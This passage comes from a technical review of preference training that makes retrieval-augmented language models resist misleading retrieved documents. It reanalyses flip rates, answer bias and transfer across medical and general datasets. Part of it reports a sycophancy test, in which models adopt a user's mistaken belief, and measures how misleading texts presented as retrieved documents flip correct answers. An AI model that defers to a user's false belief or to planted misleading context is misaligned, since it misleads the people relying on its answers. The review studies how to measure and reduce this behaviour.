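| Helpful flip rate | 51% | 52% | 44% |

The same calculation is impossible for the trained model because the paper doesn't give that model's accuracy without reports. It reports that the error rate fell by an average of 42.9 percent and the over-reliance ratio by 47.3 percent. At least the first figure must be a relative fall, because the error rate with plain retrieval was below 34 percent.

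Together, the two falls imply that harmful flips became about 70 percent less common. Of every 100 errors before training, about 51 were harmful flips and 49 were questions the model got wrong both times. After training, 57 errors remained, about 15 of them harmful flips and 42 wrong both times. This estimate is rough because it treats averages over three datasets as one dataset, but it is evidence against the pattern of Model A, in which errors of the second kind multiplied. The trained model did not lose many helpful flips in becoming more resistant, unless some other improvement hid that loss.

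Xia and colleagues also publish an attention map, which shows how much weight the model places on each part of the prompt. In one randomly selected case, the trained model put less weight on the retrieved reports and more on the question. They conclude that the model now relies more on its own knowledge. A single case can't establish a general change, and a model that had learned to ignore all reports would show the same shift. Averages over many cases would be more useful if they separated helpful from misleading reports, because a selective model should reduce its attention mainly to the misleading ones.

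### One rate, two definitions

The largest reported improvement is in *MMed-RAG*, where Xia and colleagues write that the over-reliance rate on FairVLMed fell from 43.31 to 8.38 percent. But they define the 43.31 percent figure in two ways. Where it first appears, it is the share of originally correct answers that became wrong with retrieval (the harmful flip rate). In the results, it is the share of errors that retrieval caused (the over-reliance ratio).

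The two definitions imply very different amounts of harm. The untrained model was right on 63.03 percent of questions without reports, so a harmful flip rate of 43.31 percent would mean about 27 harmful flips per 100 questions. If the model's error rate with retrieval was 33.79 percent, as in *RULE*, an over-reliance ratio of 43.31 percent would mean about 15. The second definition is more plausible because *RULE* reports an over-reliance ratio of 47.44 percent for the same model and dataset, whereas the first definition would imply a ratio of about 81 percent.

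The definition matters just as much after training, although the improvement would be large under either one. The full system has an error rate of 12.06 percent, so if 8.38 percent of those errors are harmful flips, harmful flips affect about one question in 100. If 8.38 percent is instead the harmful flip rate, and the model still answers 63 percent of questions correctly without reports, they affect about five in 100.

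The over-reliance rate's denominator also affects comparisons between models. Med-Flamingo, another open medical model, has a rate of 33.74 percent, lower than LLaVA-Med-1.5's 43.31 percent, but it answers only 42 percent of the FairVLMed questions correctly without reports. If the rate is a share of errors, Med-Flamingo may look better just because it makes so many errors of other kinds. The same uncertainty applies to GPT-4o's rate of 24.80 percent.

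Xia and colleagues' other measure, the share of wrong answers to the noisy image that the reports corrected, fell from 55.08 to 28.19 percent. A model that ignored the reports would lower both this rate and the over-reliance rate, so the two falls don't show that the model uses reports selectively. Testing that would also require the share of wrong answers to the real image that the reports corrected, which is missing.

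*HeteroRAG* (Chen et al.) comes closer because it measures both kinds of flip. The preference-trained model did better on both than a model trained with SFT on prompts with documents and reports, and it could not have done so by ignoring the documents.

### Learning the dataset instead of the balance

Both papers by Xia and colleagues took preference pairs from the training splits of the datasets they tested on. GPT-4 wrote the training and test questions from the same kinds of report with the same instructions. Training on these pairs could therefore raise a model's accuracy by making it better at reading these images or guessing the usual answers, even if the model handled misleading reports no better than before.

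The FairVLMed results suggest that preference training also corrected some errors that retrieval had not caused. With plain retrieval, the untrained model was right on 66.21 percent of questions, and harmful flips accounted for another 16.03 percent. Repairing all of those flips and nothing else would have raised accuracy to 82.24 percent, but preference training raised it to 84.81 percent. The trained model must therefore have correctly answered some questions that the untrained model got wrong both with and without the reports. This again assumes that the over-reliance ratio comes from the same test with plain retrieval. On the two X-ray datasets, the gains stayed below this ceiling, so the same conclusion can't be drawn.

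The natural control would be SFT on the same questions, in two versions, neither of which *RULE* includes. The first would train on the images, questions and reference answers without reports, to show how much the model gains from learning the dataset. The second would add the reports to the prompt, to show how much the dispreferred answers add. Both versions should use the same number of examples as the preference training, and the developer should test both with reports in the prompt.

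Chen and colleagues trained a model without documents and also tested their preference-trained model with retrieval removed. The table gives accuracy on three test sets that supplied no training questions, covering radiology (OMVQA-Rad), eye images (OMVQA-Oph) and tissue images (Quilt-VQA).

| Lingshu-7B | OMVQA-Rad | OMVQA-Oph | Quilt-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no retrieval | 74.92% | 80.83% | 49.27% |
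| SFT without documents, no retrieval | 75.00% | 82.17% | 63.85% |
| Preference training, no retrieval | 74.33% | 80.58% | 49.85% |
| Preference training, with retrieval | 80.42% | 86.00% | 72.89% |

SFT without any documents gained 14.6 points on Quilt-VQA, more than half of the full system's 23.6-point gain. Without this control, readers could easily credit all 23.6 points to better use of retrieved text. But on OMVQA-Rad, SFT gained almost nothing.

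The trained model does no better than the original in the third row, which is evidence against the idea that preference training simply taught it to read images.

This control is only partial, for three reasons. First, none of these test sets supplied training questions, and learning a dataset would help most on the datasets that did. Second, the flip pairs always had retrieved material in the prompt, so anything the model learned about the questions might appear only when such material is present. Giving the trained model unrelated documents would test that. Third, the table has no row for the untrained model with the same retrieval, so part of the gain could still come from the improved search.

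A further comparison raises some doubt about how general the improvement was. With reports but no documents, the preference-trained system scored 74.17 percent on OMVQA-Rad, 79.08 on OMVQA-Oph and 53.94 on Quilt-VQA. MedDr, a baseline that adds reports when the model answers, scored 75.08, 79.50 and 53.35. If preference training had taught the model to judge reports in general, the system should have had a clearer lead. But the missing documents may have put it at a disadvantage, since it was trained on prompts that contained both reports and documents.

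### How often the right answer is "yes"

A model can also gain accuracy by learning which answer is more common. Published scores are often enough to check for this. Let *p* be the share of questions whose reference answer is "yes", *A* the accuracy, *P* the precision (the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right) and *R* the recall (the share of "yes" questions it answers with "yes"). Wrong "no" answers make up (1 − *R*)*p* of all questions, and wrong "yes" answers make up *Rp*(1/*P* − 1). Together they equal the error rate, 1 − *A*, so

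$$
p = \frac{1 - A}{1 + R/P - 2R}
$$

On IU-Xray, the untrained model's accuracy of 0.7547, precision of 0.5317 and recall of 0.8049 imply that the share of questions with a positive correct answer is 0.2453/0.904, the 27 percent used earlier. On FairVLMed, its scores imply 84 percent. Four of the five other baselines in that table in *RULE* give 86.1 percent for the same questions, so 86 is probably the better estimate.

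A model that answered "yes" to every FairVLMed question would score about 86 percent. The full *RULE* system scored 87.12 and *MMed-RAG* scored 87.94. Preference training with plain retrieval scored 84.81, slightly less than always answering "yes".

To check whether the trained model has merely learned to say "yes", one can compare how often it says "yes" when the correct answer is "yes" and when it is "no". *CheXpercept* (2026) used this kind of gap on one stage of a chest X-ray test and found that it was less than 5 points for nine of ten open models. Their accuracy of nearly 50 percent came from a fixed preference for one answer and showed no ability to tell the two cases apart.

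For *RULE* on FairVLMed, the gap is uncertain because the published scores contradict each other. An F1 score must lie between the precision and the recall, but the reported F1 of 92.89 is below both the precision of 93.57 and the recall of 96.69. The table therefore gives two results, one assuming the precision is right and the other assuming the accuracy is right. Both accept the recall and use 86.1 percent as the share of "yes" questions.

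| FairVLMed | All answers that are "yes" | "Yes" when the answer is yes | "Yes" when the answer is no | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 56% | 61% | 28% | 33 points |
| *RULE*, if the precision is right | 89% | 97% | 41% | 56 points |
| *RULE*, if the accuracy is right | 93% | 97% | 72% | 25 points |

If the precision is right, the trained model distinguishes the two kinds of question much better than before, and its accuracy should have been about 91 percent. If the accuracy is right, the trained model is somewhat worse at distinguishing them, and its accuracy rose because it answered "yes" far more often.

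Other published figures give mixed evidence. An accuracy of 87.12 with the reported recall implies an F1 of 92.8, almost exactly the published value, which suggests the precision is the misprint. But *MMed-RAG* lists an AUC for *RULE* of 77.08, up from 63.05 for the untrained model. A model that always answered "yes" would have an AUC of 50. Some real improvement therefore seems likely, but its size is unclear. The F1 for MIMIC-CXR is also impossible, since it is higher than both the precision and the recall.

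The IU-Xray scores are consistent and more encouraging. The share of "yes" answers fell from 41 to 29 percent, close to the true 27. Precision rose from 53 to 75 percent while recall stayed at about 81, whereas a simple shift towards "no" would also have made the model miss more true findings. The model clearly became better at telling "yes" cases from "no" cases on this dataset, but the scores don't show whether it read the X-rays better or used the reports better.

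The mined pairs can easily teach a model to favour one answer. If harmful flips are equally common on questions whose correct answer is "Yes" and those whose correct answer is "No", about 86 percent of the FairVLMed pairs will prefer "Yes" and 73 percent of the IU-Xray pairs will prefer "No". A model can satisfy most of them by learning to answer "Yes" for eye photographs and "No" for X-rays. Preference training can change which answer a model favours. In *VaPR* (2025), which used it on general images, models that had favoured "yes" came to answer "no" more often than "yes". The paper attributes this to better perception and reasoning. A developer can remove most of the incentive to favour one answer by using equal numbers of pairs that prefer "Yes" and "No".

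The score from always giving the most common answer takes little work to report. *Harnessing Medical Visual-Language Models with Agentic Evidence Management* (2026) lists it for each of its test sets. On one set of polyp images, it is 72 percent, while random guessing scores 50. Testing a model without images is a separate check that also detects habits tied to the wording of particular questions. In *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation*, the seven models averaged 76 percent with the image and 54 percent without it.

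### A checklist for reporting results

- **Accuracy:** Test the model before and after training without context, with helpful context and with misleading context. Run the conflicts in both directions.
- **Flips:** Publish the counts in all four cells of the two-by-two table, so that readers can calculate any rate they need.
- **Chance:** Include the flip rate for repeated prompts and for prompts with unrelated documents. Calculate margins of error by patient or image if several questions share one.
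- **Answer lean:** Give the share of "yes" answers beside the true share, the score of the most common answer and, for image questions, the score without the image.
- **Controls:** Compare with SFT on the same questions, and test the untrained model with the same retrieval as the trained one.

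## Transfer to other datasets, domains and models

A developer who trains on mined pairs usually wants the benefit to extend beyond the data that supplied them. It could extend in four ways:

- to new questions from the same source, such as other X-rays from the same collection
- to a new dataset with a similar task
- to a new domain or task, such as from general knowledge to medicine, or from yes-or-no questions to written reports
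- to a new base model, on which the developer mines the errors and trains again

The main results for *RULE* and *MMed-RAG* are for the easiest kind of transfer, to new questions from the same source. In *RULE*, Xia and colleagues had two collections of chest X-rays, but they do not report training on preference pairs from one and testing on questions from the other.

### An outside test of the medical methods

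Chen and colleagues reran both methods to compare them with their own, *HeteroRAG*. They applied them to Lingshu-7B instead of LLaVA-Med-1.5 and tested them on eight sets of yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. Three of these sets are out-of-distribution, meaning they supplied no training questions.

The table gives accuracy on those three datasets, which cover radiology, eye and tissue images. Among the competing methods, MedDr only adds reports to the prompt, while FactMM-RAG trains with ordinary SFT on prompts that include the retrieved report.

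| Lingshu-7B | Training with reports | OMVQA-Rad | OMVQA-Oph | Quilt-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no retrieval | None | 74.92% | 80.83% | 49.27% |
| MedDr | None | 75.08% | 79.50% | 53.35% |
| *RULE* | Harmful flips | 74.67% | 79.50% | 60.35% |
| *MMed-RAG* | Harmful flips, helpful flips and image swaps | 76.33% | 79.08% | 67.35% |
| FactMM-RAG | SFT | 75.58% | 81.50% | 69.68% |

On radiology and eye images, neither preference method clearly helped. *RULE* scored slightly below the untrained model on both, and *MMed-RAG* scored 1.4 points above the untrained model on one and 1.8 points below it on the other. Each set has 1,200 questions, so chance alone could move a score by more than 2 points.

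*RULE* gained 11 points on Quilt-VQA and *MMed-RAG* gained 18, too much to be chance even with only 343 questions. But much simpler changes also raised Lingshu-7B's score there. For example, DoLa, which changes how the model picks each word and uses no training or retrieval, raised it to 66.76 percent. LLaVA-Med-7B, an older model that scores more than 20 points below Lingshu-7B on the other two sets, reached 66.18 percent on Quilt-VQA without any added method. Lingshu-7B therefore seems to have had a particular problem with Quilt-VQA, perhaps a bias towards one answer. Preference training may have corrected that without improving how the model used reports.

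The next table compares the trained methods with MedDr to separate the effect of training from the effect of adding reports. The first column averages the five sets that have training questions.

| Gain over MedDr, in points | Five sets with training questions | OMVQA-Rad and OMVQA-Oph | Quilt-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RULE* | +2.5 | −0.2 | +7.0 |
| *MMed-RAG* | +4.2 | +0.4 | +14.0 |
| FactMM-RAG | +6.6 | +1.3 | +16.3 |

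Most of the benefit disappeared on new datasets other than Quilt-VQA. SFT also did better than both preference methods in every column, so the dispreferred answers gave no visible advantage here.

Chen and colleagues gave all the methods the same reports and the same retriever, but they do not state which training questions each rival used or how many pairs the mining found. They also report only accuracy for the rivals, not flip rates. In their retrieval test, a retriever trained on *RULE*'s data ranked an X-ray's own report among the top five 32 percent of the time, while their own retriever did so 79 percent of the time. Better reports should mislead the model less often, so the mining may have found few harmful flips to train *RULE* on. The comparison may therefore understate how well *RULE* would work for a developer with a poor retriever.

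### From Natural Questions to other factual questions

The evidence is better for text. In *RPO*, Yan and colleagues trained only on data from Natural Questions and tested on that dataset and three others. The table shows accuracy for Llama-2-7B, with retrieved documents in every case.

| Training | Natural Questions | PopQA | TriviaQA | RGB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 48.8% | 52.5% | 91.6% |
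| SFT | 36.0% | 51.3% | 54.3% | 94.6% |
| SFT, then DPO | 43.5% | 53.6% | 51.7% | 96.3% |
| SFT, then *RPO* | 45.3% | 55.8% | 57.6% | 97.3% |

Plain DPO nearly doubled accuracy on Natural Questions but raised it by an average of only 2.9 points on the other three datasets. On TriviaQA, it erased the gain from SFT and left the model slightly worse than before any training.

*RPO* improved scores on all four datasets, by 23.3 points on Natural Questions and by an average of 5.9 points on the others. The comparison of averages is slightly unfair to *RPO*, because it could gain at most 8.4 points on RGB and gained 5.7.

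The drop on TriviaQA may reflect how much the model knows. The counts in *Divide-Then-Align* showed that Llama-2-7B can answer far more of TriviaQA from memory than of Natural Questions. Pairs mined from Natural Questions are therefore likely to include many helpful flips and few harmful ones, which would teach the model to favour documents. That habit would hurt accuracy more on TriviaQA, where the model's memory is more often right. Yan and colleagues do not report the proportions of helpful and harmful flips, so this explanation is untested. It also does not explain why the retrieval term in *RPO*'s loss prevented the drop.

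Accuracy on a new dataset can also improve without the model getting better at handling conflicts. Yan and colleagues tested for this by separating out the PopQA questions on which the model's memory and the retrieved documents disagreed. SFT raised overall PopQA accuracy by 2.5 points but did not improve the model on these questions. RPO did improve it on them, which is the strongest sign in the study that the model learned something general about choosing between sources.

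With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, more of the benefit carried over. *RPO* raised accuracy by 10.6 points on Natural Questions, 8.6 on TriviaQA, 6.4 on PopQA and 3.7 on RGB, where it reached 100 percent. Yan and colleagues did not run SFT or plain DPO on this model, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the preference loss. All four datasets consist of factual questions with short answers, so this tests the method on new data but hardly on a new task.

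### From general questions to medicine

*KnowPO* tests a larger shift, from general to medical questions. Zhang and colleagues trained on SQuAD 2.0 and tested on 4,000 questions from CMB, a medical collection for doctors, nurses, technicians and pharmacists. They built the conflicting contexts from medical documents and lists of medical facts.

Baichuan2-7B's adherence, the share of answers that followed a conflicting document, was 58.69 percent before training. SFT raised it to 95.66 percent, and DPO then raised it to 96.23. Nearly all of the improvement came from SFT, and the 0.57 points that DPO added are about as large as the reported error. But DPO could not have added much, because SFT had already brought the model close to 100 percent. On Llama2-13B, SFT raised adherence from 60.95 to only 83.88 percent, and DPO then raised it to 87.46.

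The next table shows how many points each stage added to adherence on this test and the three general ones. The version of RGB used here is in Chinese. KNOT is another set of general questions with altered facts.

| Test questions | Baichuan2-7B, SFT | Baichuan2-7B, DPO | Llama2-13B, SFT | Llama2-13B, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 (training source) | +27.6 | +9.6 | +23.3 | +0.2 |
| RGB | +24.5 | +4.0 | +11.0 | +3.5 |
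| KNOT | +38.0 | +5.5 | +20.6 | +6.8 |
| CMB (medicine) | +37.0 | +0.6 | +22.9 | +3.6 |

DPO added an average of 4.9 points on the two new general datasets, the same as on new questions from SQuAD 2.0. In medicine, it added an average of 2.1 points.

Resistance to irrelevant documents transferred less well. On CMB, the share of answers that stayed the same when irrelevant documents were added rose from 10.66 to 24.12 percent for Baichuan2-7B and from 8.21 to 21.24 percent for Llama2-13B. Both trained models still changed more than three-quarters of their answers, a larger share than on SQuAD 2.0. Only the adherence scores were higher on CMB, although Zhang and colleagues write that scores were higher there because the contexts were less challenging.

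The test also doesn't measure whether medical answers became more accurate. The tendency to follow relevant documents transferred to medicine, but it helps patients only if those documents are right.

### When the form of the answer changes

In *RULE*, Xia and colleagues compared pairs mined from yes-or-no questions with pairs mined from image descriptions, which the model wrote when prompted with "Please describe this medical image". They tested each version of the model on yes-or-no questions. The figures for the model trained without pairs come from the paper's results with plain retrieval, which the other rows also appear to use.

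| Source of the pairs | IU-Xray | FairVLMed | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pairs | 77.15% | 66.21% | 67.35% |
| Image descriptions | 81.61% | 67.49% | 77.42% |
| Yes-or-no questions | 84.07% | 84.81% | 80.14% |
| Both | 76.33% | 67.96% | 78.99% |

Training on description pairs gave about two-thirds of the benefit of training on yes-or-no pairs on IU-Xray and more than three-quarters on MIMIC-CXR, but only 7 percent on FairVLMed. So training on one form of answer can help with another, but not reliably. Xia and colleagues suggest that descriptions push the model's answers away from the retrieved text without teaching it to balance the two sources.

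More surprisingly, the mixture scored 67.96 percent on FairVLMed, while yes-or-no pairs alone reached 84.81 percent. Length could be one reason, since a pair of long descriptions can change the model's weights much more than a pair of one-word answers. The mixture may also have contained fewer yes-or-no pairs, but the paper does not give the number of each kind. Developers who add a new format to the training data should check that it hasn't made the model worse at the original task.

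A study without retrieval also suggests that a text's format can affect transfer more than its subject does. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to summarise informal Reddit posts, then tested it on formal news articles. Another language model judged how often its summaries were better than human-written ones. Adding DPO on Reddit preferences after SFT raised this share from 60 to 85 percent on Reddit posts, but only from 36 to 38 percent on news. When a model was trained on an engineering forum and tested on a cooking forum with the same format, its scores on the two forums differed by only 2 points.

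They also found a partial remedy, which was to include news summaries as well as Reddit ones in the SFT stage. DPO on the same Reddit preferences then brought the score on news to 68.5 percent. For harmful flips, the equivalent would be to include correct answers from the new domain in SFT, even if all the preference pairs come from the old one. None of the retrieval studies here tested this, but it would take little effort to try, since correct answers are easier to collect than mined errors.

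### New base models

Xia and colleagues also ran *RULE*'s preference training on LLaVA-Med-1.0, where it raised accuracy by an average of 16.7 percent across the three datasets. This supports the method, but LLaVA-Med-1.0 is the predecessor of the model they had already used, and the test questions again came from the same sources as the training data.

*HeteroRAG* covers a wider range. Chen and colleagues mined new pairs and trained separately for each of three models.

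| Gain from the full system, in points | OMVQA-Rad | OMVQA-Oph | Quilt-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med-7B | +6.0 | +11.6 | +2.9 |
| HuatuoGPT-V-7B | +4.8 | +2.5 | +4.4 |
| Lingshu-7B | +5.5 | +5.2 | +23.6 |

All nine results are positive, but they reflect the combined effect of preference training and a much better search system. The first two models gained little on Quilt-VQA, which is further evidence that Lingshu-7B's large gain there had a cause specific to that model.

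How much *RULE* improves report writing can depend heavily on the base model. In the original study, it raised LLaVA-Med-1.5's score on IU-Xray reports from 9.64 to 27.53 on BLEU, a measure of overlap in wording. Chen and colleagues repeated the task with Lingshu-7B, a stronger model that started at 18.50. Retrieval alone raised its score to 23.04, and *RULE* raised it to 23.95. On MIMIC-CXR reports, *RULE* scored 0.14 points lower than retrieval alone. Preference training added little once Lingshu-7B had similar reports to work from.

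Stronger models may generally gain less from elaborate training of this kind. *Revisiting Robust RAG* (Ding, Tao and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods of fine-tuning a model on prompts that include documents. None of the methods used dispreferred answers. Across the methods, the average share of exactly correct answers ranged from 35.6 to 46.7 percent for Llama-2-7B and from 41.4 to 49.2 percent for the newer Llama-3-8B. The choice of method mattered less for the newer model, but the difference of about 8 points between the best and worst methods is still large enough to matter.

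Ding and colleagues also trained models on HotpotQA and tested them on three other datasets. Training on documents picked at random from the search results worked about as well as using a loss designed to even out performance across good and bad documents. For an ordinary question-answering system, simple SFT with varied documents is therefore worth trying before mining any errors. But they measured only overall accuracy, not flips.

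### Training against only one kind of error

The clearest example of failed transfer comes from a method close to *RULE*. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) added a short misleading text to each question, such as a false answer key or a sentence from a supposed retrieved document. They collected harmful flips, where the model answered correctly without the text but incorrectly with it, from Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. The preferred response was normally the model's own correct response without the text, including its reasoning, and the dispreferred response was its incorrect one.

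One version of the training used DPO with only the misleading prompts. The paper's own method, SCOPE, reused each pair of responses in four prompts, one each with misleading, correct, irrelevant and no context. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 new questions of the same style, and its last column gives the harmful flip rate with misleading context.

| Model and training | No context | Misleading context | Correct context | Harmful flip rate |
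|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 94.5% | 62.5% | 98.1% | 35.0% |
| DPO, misleading only | 91.7% | 80.5% | 95.4% | 19.1% |
| SFT, all four prompts | 93.4% | 81.0% | 96.7% | 17.4% |
| SCOPE | 95.0% | 80.7% | 98.1% | 16.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | 69.5% | 54.4% | 78.5% | 31.5% |
| DPO, misleading only | 70.9% | 63.3% | 56.4% | 23.3% |
| SFT, all four prompts | 67.5% | 61.7% | 73.5% | 20.4% |
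| SCOPE | 72.0% | 63.1% | 80.0% | 20.6% |

Training Llama-3.2-3B on misleading prompts alone reduced harmful flips but lowered its accuracy with correct context from 78.5 to 56.4 percent. If it had learned to ignore the added text, it would have scored about 71 percent, as it did without context. It scored 14.5 points lower, so it had apparently learned to contradict the text, even when the text was right. The same training lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy with correct context by only 2.7 points. The harm done by a recipe can vary this much between base models, which is a good reason to repeat the full set of tests after any change of model.

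SCOPE avoided this damage. Its correct-context pairs penalise a model for contradicting correct text, which is what went wrong with Llama-3.2-3B. They penalise general distrust less than Sun and colleagues argue, because the preferred response is usually one the model gave without context. A model that ignored all added text would therefore satisfy nearly all the pairs. Neither model started ignoring added text, however, and correct context still raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy by 8 points after SCOPE, compared with 9 before. SFT on the same four prompts reduced harmful flips about as much as SCOPE did, so the dispreferred responses mainly helped preserve accuracy with correct context or no context.

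Sun and colleagues then tested the trained models on three outside tasks. GSM-IC adds irrelevant facts to maths problems, GSM-Plus alters maths problems in various ways, and a sycophancy test checks whether a model repeats a user's stated belief instead of giving the correct answer.

| Model and training | GSM-IC accuracy | GSM-Plus accuracy | Sycophancy test accuracy | Follows the user's belief |
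|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 98.3% | 84.0% | 57.0% | 18.0% |
| DPO, misleading only | 99.0% | 85.3% | 57.3% | 16.0% |
| SCOPE | 99.7% | 87.3% | 60.3% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | 80.7% | 64.0% | 53.0% | 14.3% |
| DPO, misleading only | 90.0% | 63.3% | 51.0% | 13.0% |
| SCOPE | 90.7% | 66.0% | 53.3% | 14.0% |

SCOPE raised every accuracy score, which suggests that the training did no general harm. But each test had only 300 questions, and only Llama-3.2-3B's 10-point gain on GSM-IC is clearly larger than chance. DPO on misleading prompts alone raised that score nearly as much, so the gain doesn't depend on balanced pairs.

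The last column is the most relevant to harmful flips, because a user's mistaken belief is itself a misleading text. SCOPE left it almost unchanged. On questions in the original style, SCOPE training had reduced flips caused by user beliefs from 14.3 to 6.8 percent for Qwen3-4B and from 37.2 to 24.7 percent for Llama-3.2-3B, but this improvement did not clearly transfer to the new format.

How often a misleading text changes a correct answer also depends on how the text is presented. Before training, Qwen3-4B made harmful flips in 52.0 percent of cases when the text appeared as a retrieved document and in 15.8 percent when it appeared as a forum reply. SCOPE lowered these rates to 24.7 and 10.6 percent. A developer who collects errors using only one kind of source may therefore get a model that is still easily misled by another.

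### Training with one retriever

Errors also depend on how the context is retrieved. Image search tends to return cases with similar anatomy but a different disease, while text search is more likely to return the right disease from the wrong patient or year. A model trained on errors from image search may learn signs of unreliability that don't help with errors from text search.

*HeteroRAG* provides some indirect evidence. Chen and colleagues use a trained query generator, which writes a separate search query for each collection of documents. Replacing it with a search by image and text similarity lowered accuracy by 4.8 points on OMVQA-Rad, 2.1 on OMVQA-Oph and 6.1 on Quilt-VQA. Average accuracy fell to 75.5 percent, slightly below the 76.0 percent of MIRA, which also retrieves both reports and documents but trains with SFT. *HeteroRAG*'s lead over MIRA therefore depended on its search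 system.

This could have happened because the new documents were worse or because they were unfamiliar. To separate the two, one could run the model from before preference training with both retrievers. If it lost as much accuracy as the trained model, worse documents would explain the drop. If it lost less, the preference training had probably become tied to one retriever. Changing the retriever can also change how often the context is right, and therefore how much the model should rely on context rather than memory.

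A developer who expects to replace the retriever could collect preference pairs with two or three retrievers and hold out another for testing. The developer would need to generate more model answers but could reuse the same questions and reference answers.

### Tests missing on large models

*RULE*, *MMed-RAG*, *HeteroRAG*, *KnowPO*, *RPO* and SCOPE all trained models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, and their results may not hold for much larger models. When Ding and colleagues used SFT on models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, training on documents that contained the answer worked better for models up to 3 billion, but random search results worked better for larger ones. Their 70-billion-parameter model is the largest in these transfer studies, but they did not train it on preference pairs.

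Large models still make the errors that the pairs target. Sun and colleagues tested several without training them and measured harmful flip rates of 10.5 percent for GPT-5.5, 12.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 12.9 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the misleading text appeared as a retrieved document, GPT-5.5's rate was 25.5 percent. These texts were written to mislead, so ordinary search results should cause fewer flips.

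Mining pairs would be slower on a model like GPT-5.5, which made about 10 harmful flips per 100 questions, compared with 33 for Qwen3-4B given the same misleading texts. A developer would need to search roughly three times as many questions to get the same number of pairs, and probably far more with ordinary retrieved documents.

The most informative missing experiment would collect harmful and helpful flips from a large current model, train the model on them, and measure both flip rates on a dataset and with a retriever that supplied no training examples. It would also need a copy of the model trained with SFT on the same prompts for comparison, since SFT produced most of the transfer in *KnowPO* and beat both preference methods in Chen and colleagues' comparison. A medical version of the experiment could take its training pairs from one hospital's X-rays and its test questions from another's,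 with radiologists checking the reference answers.

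## When the reliability of the context changes

Context reliability is the share of cases in which the answer the context supports is correct. If it falls after training, a model can do worse even when the kinds of questions and documents stay the same. Reliability falls as documents go out of date, and it usually rises when a developer installs a better retriever.

One hypothetical model follows its documents closely, and another is more cautious. Each model's score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and "I don't know" counts as zero.

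| Contexts that are right | Follower | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −60 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 20 |
| 75% | 30 | 30 |
| 90% | 48 | 36 |
| 100% | 60 | 40 |

The model that follows the context scores higher only when more than 75 percent of contexts are right. A developer who compared the models at 90 percent would choose it, but it would score 20 points lower than the other model in a use where half the contexts were right.

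### Why a fixed policy can lose

Pham Van and Tran turned this kind of comparison into a general argument in October 2026. A policy here is any rule for choosing between the document's answer, the model's own answer and "I don't know". If nobody tells the policy the context reliability, *q*, its expected score is

$$
S(q) = q\,S_{\text{right}} + (1-q)\,S_{\text{wrong}}
$$

where *S*<sub>right</sub> and *S*<sub>wrong</sub> are its average scores on right and wrong contexts. This is a straight line in *q*. Someone who knew *q* could pick the policy with the highest line at that point. The best attainable score is therefore the maximum of many straight lines, which is a convex curve: it bends upwards and never falls below any of the lines. For the two invented models, it follows the cautious model's line up to 75 percent and the follower's line after that.

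A policy that is best at one level of context reliability is therefore not always best at another. If the model could always tell which documents were wrong, one policy would be best at every level. The proof doesn't show how much worse a policy would do in practice when the reliability changes, so that has to be measured.

Bayes' rule explains where the loss comes from. Suppose a document and the model's memory disagree, and exactly one of them is right. The document has no date, and wrong documents are three times as likely as right ones to lack a date. If documents are right in 90 percent of such conflicts, the odds that this one is right are 9 to 1 before accounting for the missing date and 3 to 1 afterwards, so the model should follow it. If documents are right in half of such conflicts, the final odds are 1 to 3, and the model should keep its own answer. The prompt is identical in both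 cases, so no policy that depends on the prompt alone can choose correctly in both.

The argument rests on these assumptions:

- Right contexts look the same in every use, and so do wrong ones. Only their proportions change. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, call this label shift. An epidemic, for example, makes a disease more common without changing its symptoms.
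- The policy never learns *q*. A system that tracked how often its past answers proved wrong could adjust.
- The share of questions for which the context offers no answer stays constant.

The label shift assumption will often fail. For example, if deliberate forgeries replace outdated pages as the main source of error, the model's score on wrong contexts will probably change, which would move the line.

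Before language models, Provost and Fawcett made the same case for systems such as fraud detectors in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*. The best classifier can change when fraud becomes more or less common, so they recommended keeping every classifier that is best under some conditions and choosing among them at run time. The choice also depends on the cost of each error. In one of their examples, the best classifier changes when a missed case becomes 25 times as costly as a false alarm, even though the proportion of cases stays the same. A hospital that fears a wrong dose more than a missed correction should likewise require more reliable documents before it lets a model follow them closely.

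### What the mix of pairs fixes

Pham Van and Tran did not test a model trained on preference pairs, so applying their argument to such models is an inference. The weights stay fixed after DPO training, so the mix of pairs determines how much evidence the model needs before it rejects a document in every later use. *KnowPO*'s test of different ratios is consistent with this: more pairs that penalized ignoring useful documents raised adherence and lowered robustness. Knowledgeable-R1 likewise resisted false contexts less when its training included fewer of them. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* cites similar findings for ordinary fine-tuning, where examples that a model can answer without the context increase its reliance on memory, and examples that contradict its memory increase its reliance on the context.

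The SCOPE experiments suggest that if every prompt contained either misleading or correct text, DPO on misleading prompts alone would help Llama-3.2-3B only when fewer than 29 percent of the texts were correct. Training on SCOPE's mixture of prompts improved accuracy with both kinds of text, so it would help at any proportion.

### Judging each document

SCOPE's result supports the counterargument that a trained model doesn't have to rely on all documents equally. It can learn to detect signs of a document's quality, or to compare the document with its parametric knowledge, and so score higher on both correct and incorrect contexts.

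Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, trained Llama-3-8B to do this with pairs of arguments instead of bare answers. The model first gives one answer from memory and one from the context. The researchers tell it which answer is right and ask it to explain why. This explanation becomes the preferred response. They then tell it the other answer is right, and its explanation for that becomes the dispreferred response. The table shows the model's average accuracy over six datasets.

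| Llama-3-8B | Right context | Wrong context |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reading | 91.8% | 10.2% |
| Weighing both answers, untrained | 79.5% | 27.5% |
| Weighing both answers, trained | 82.5% | 42.3% |

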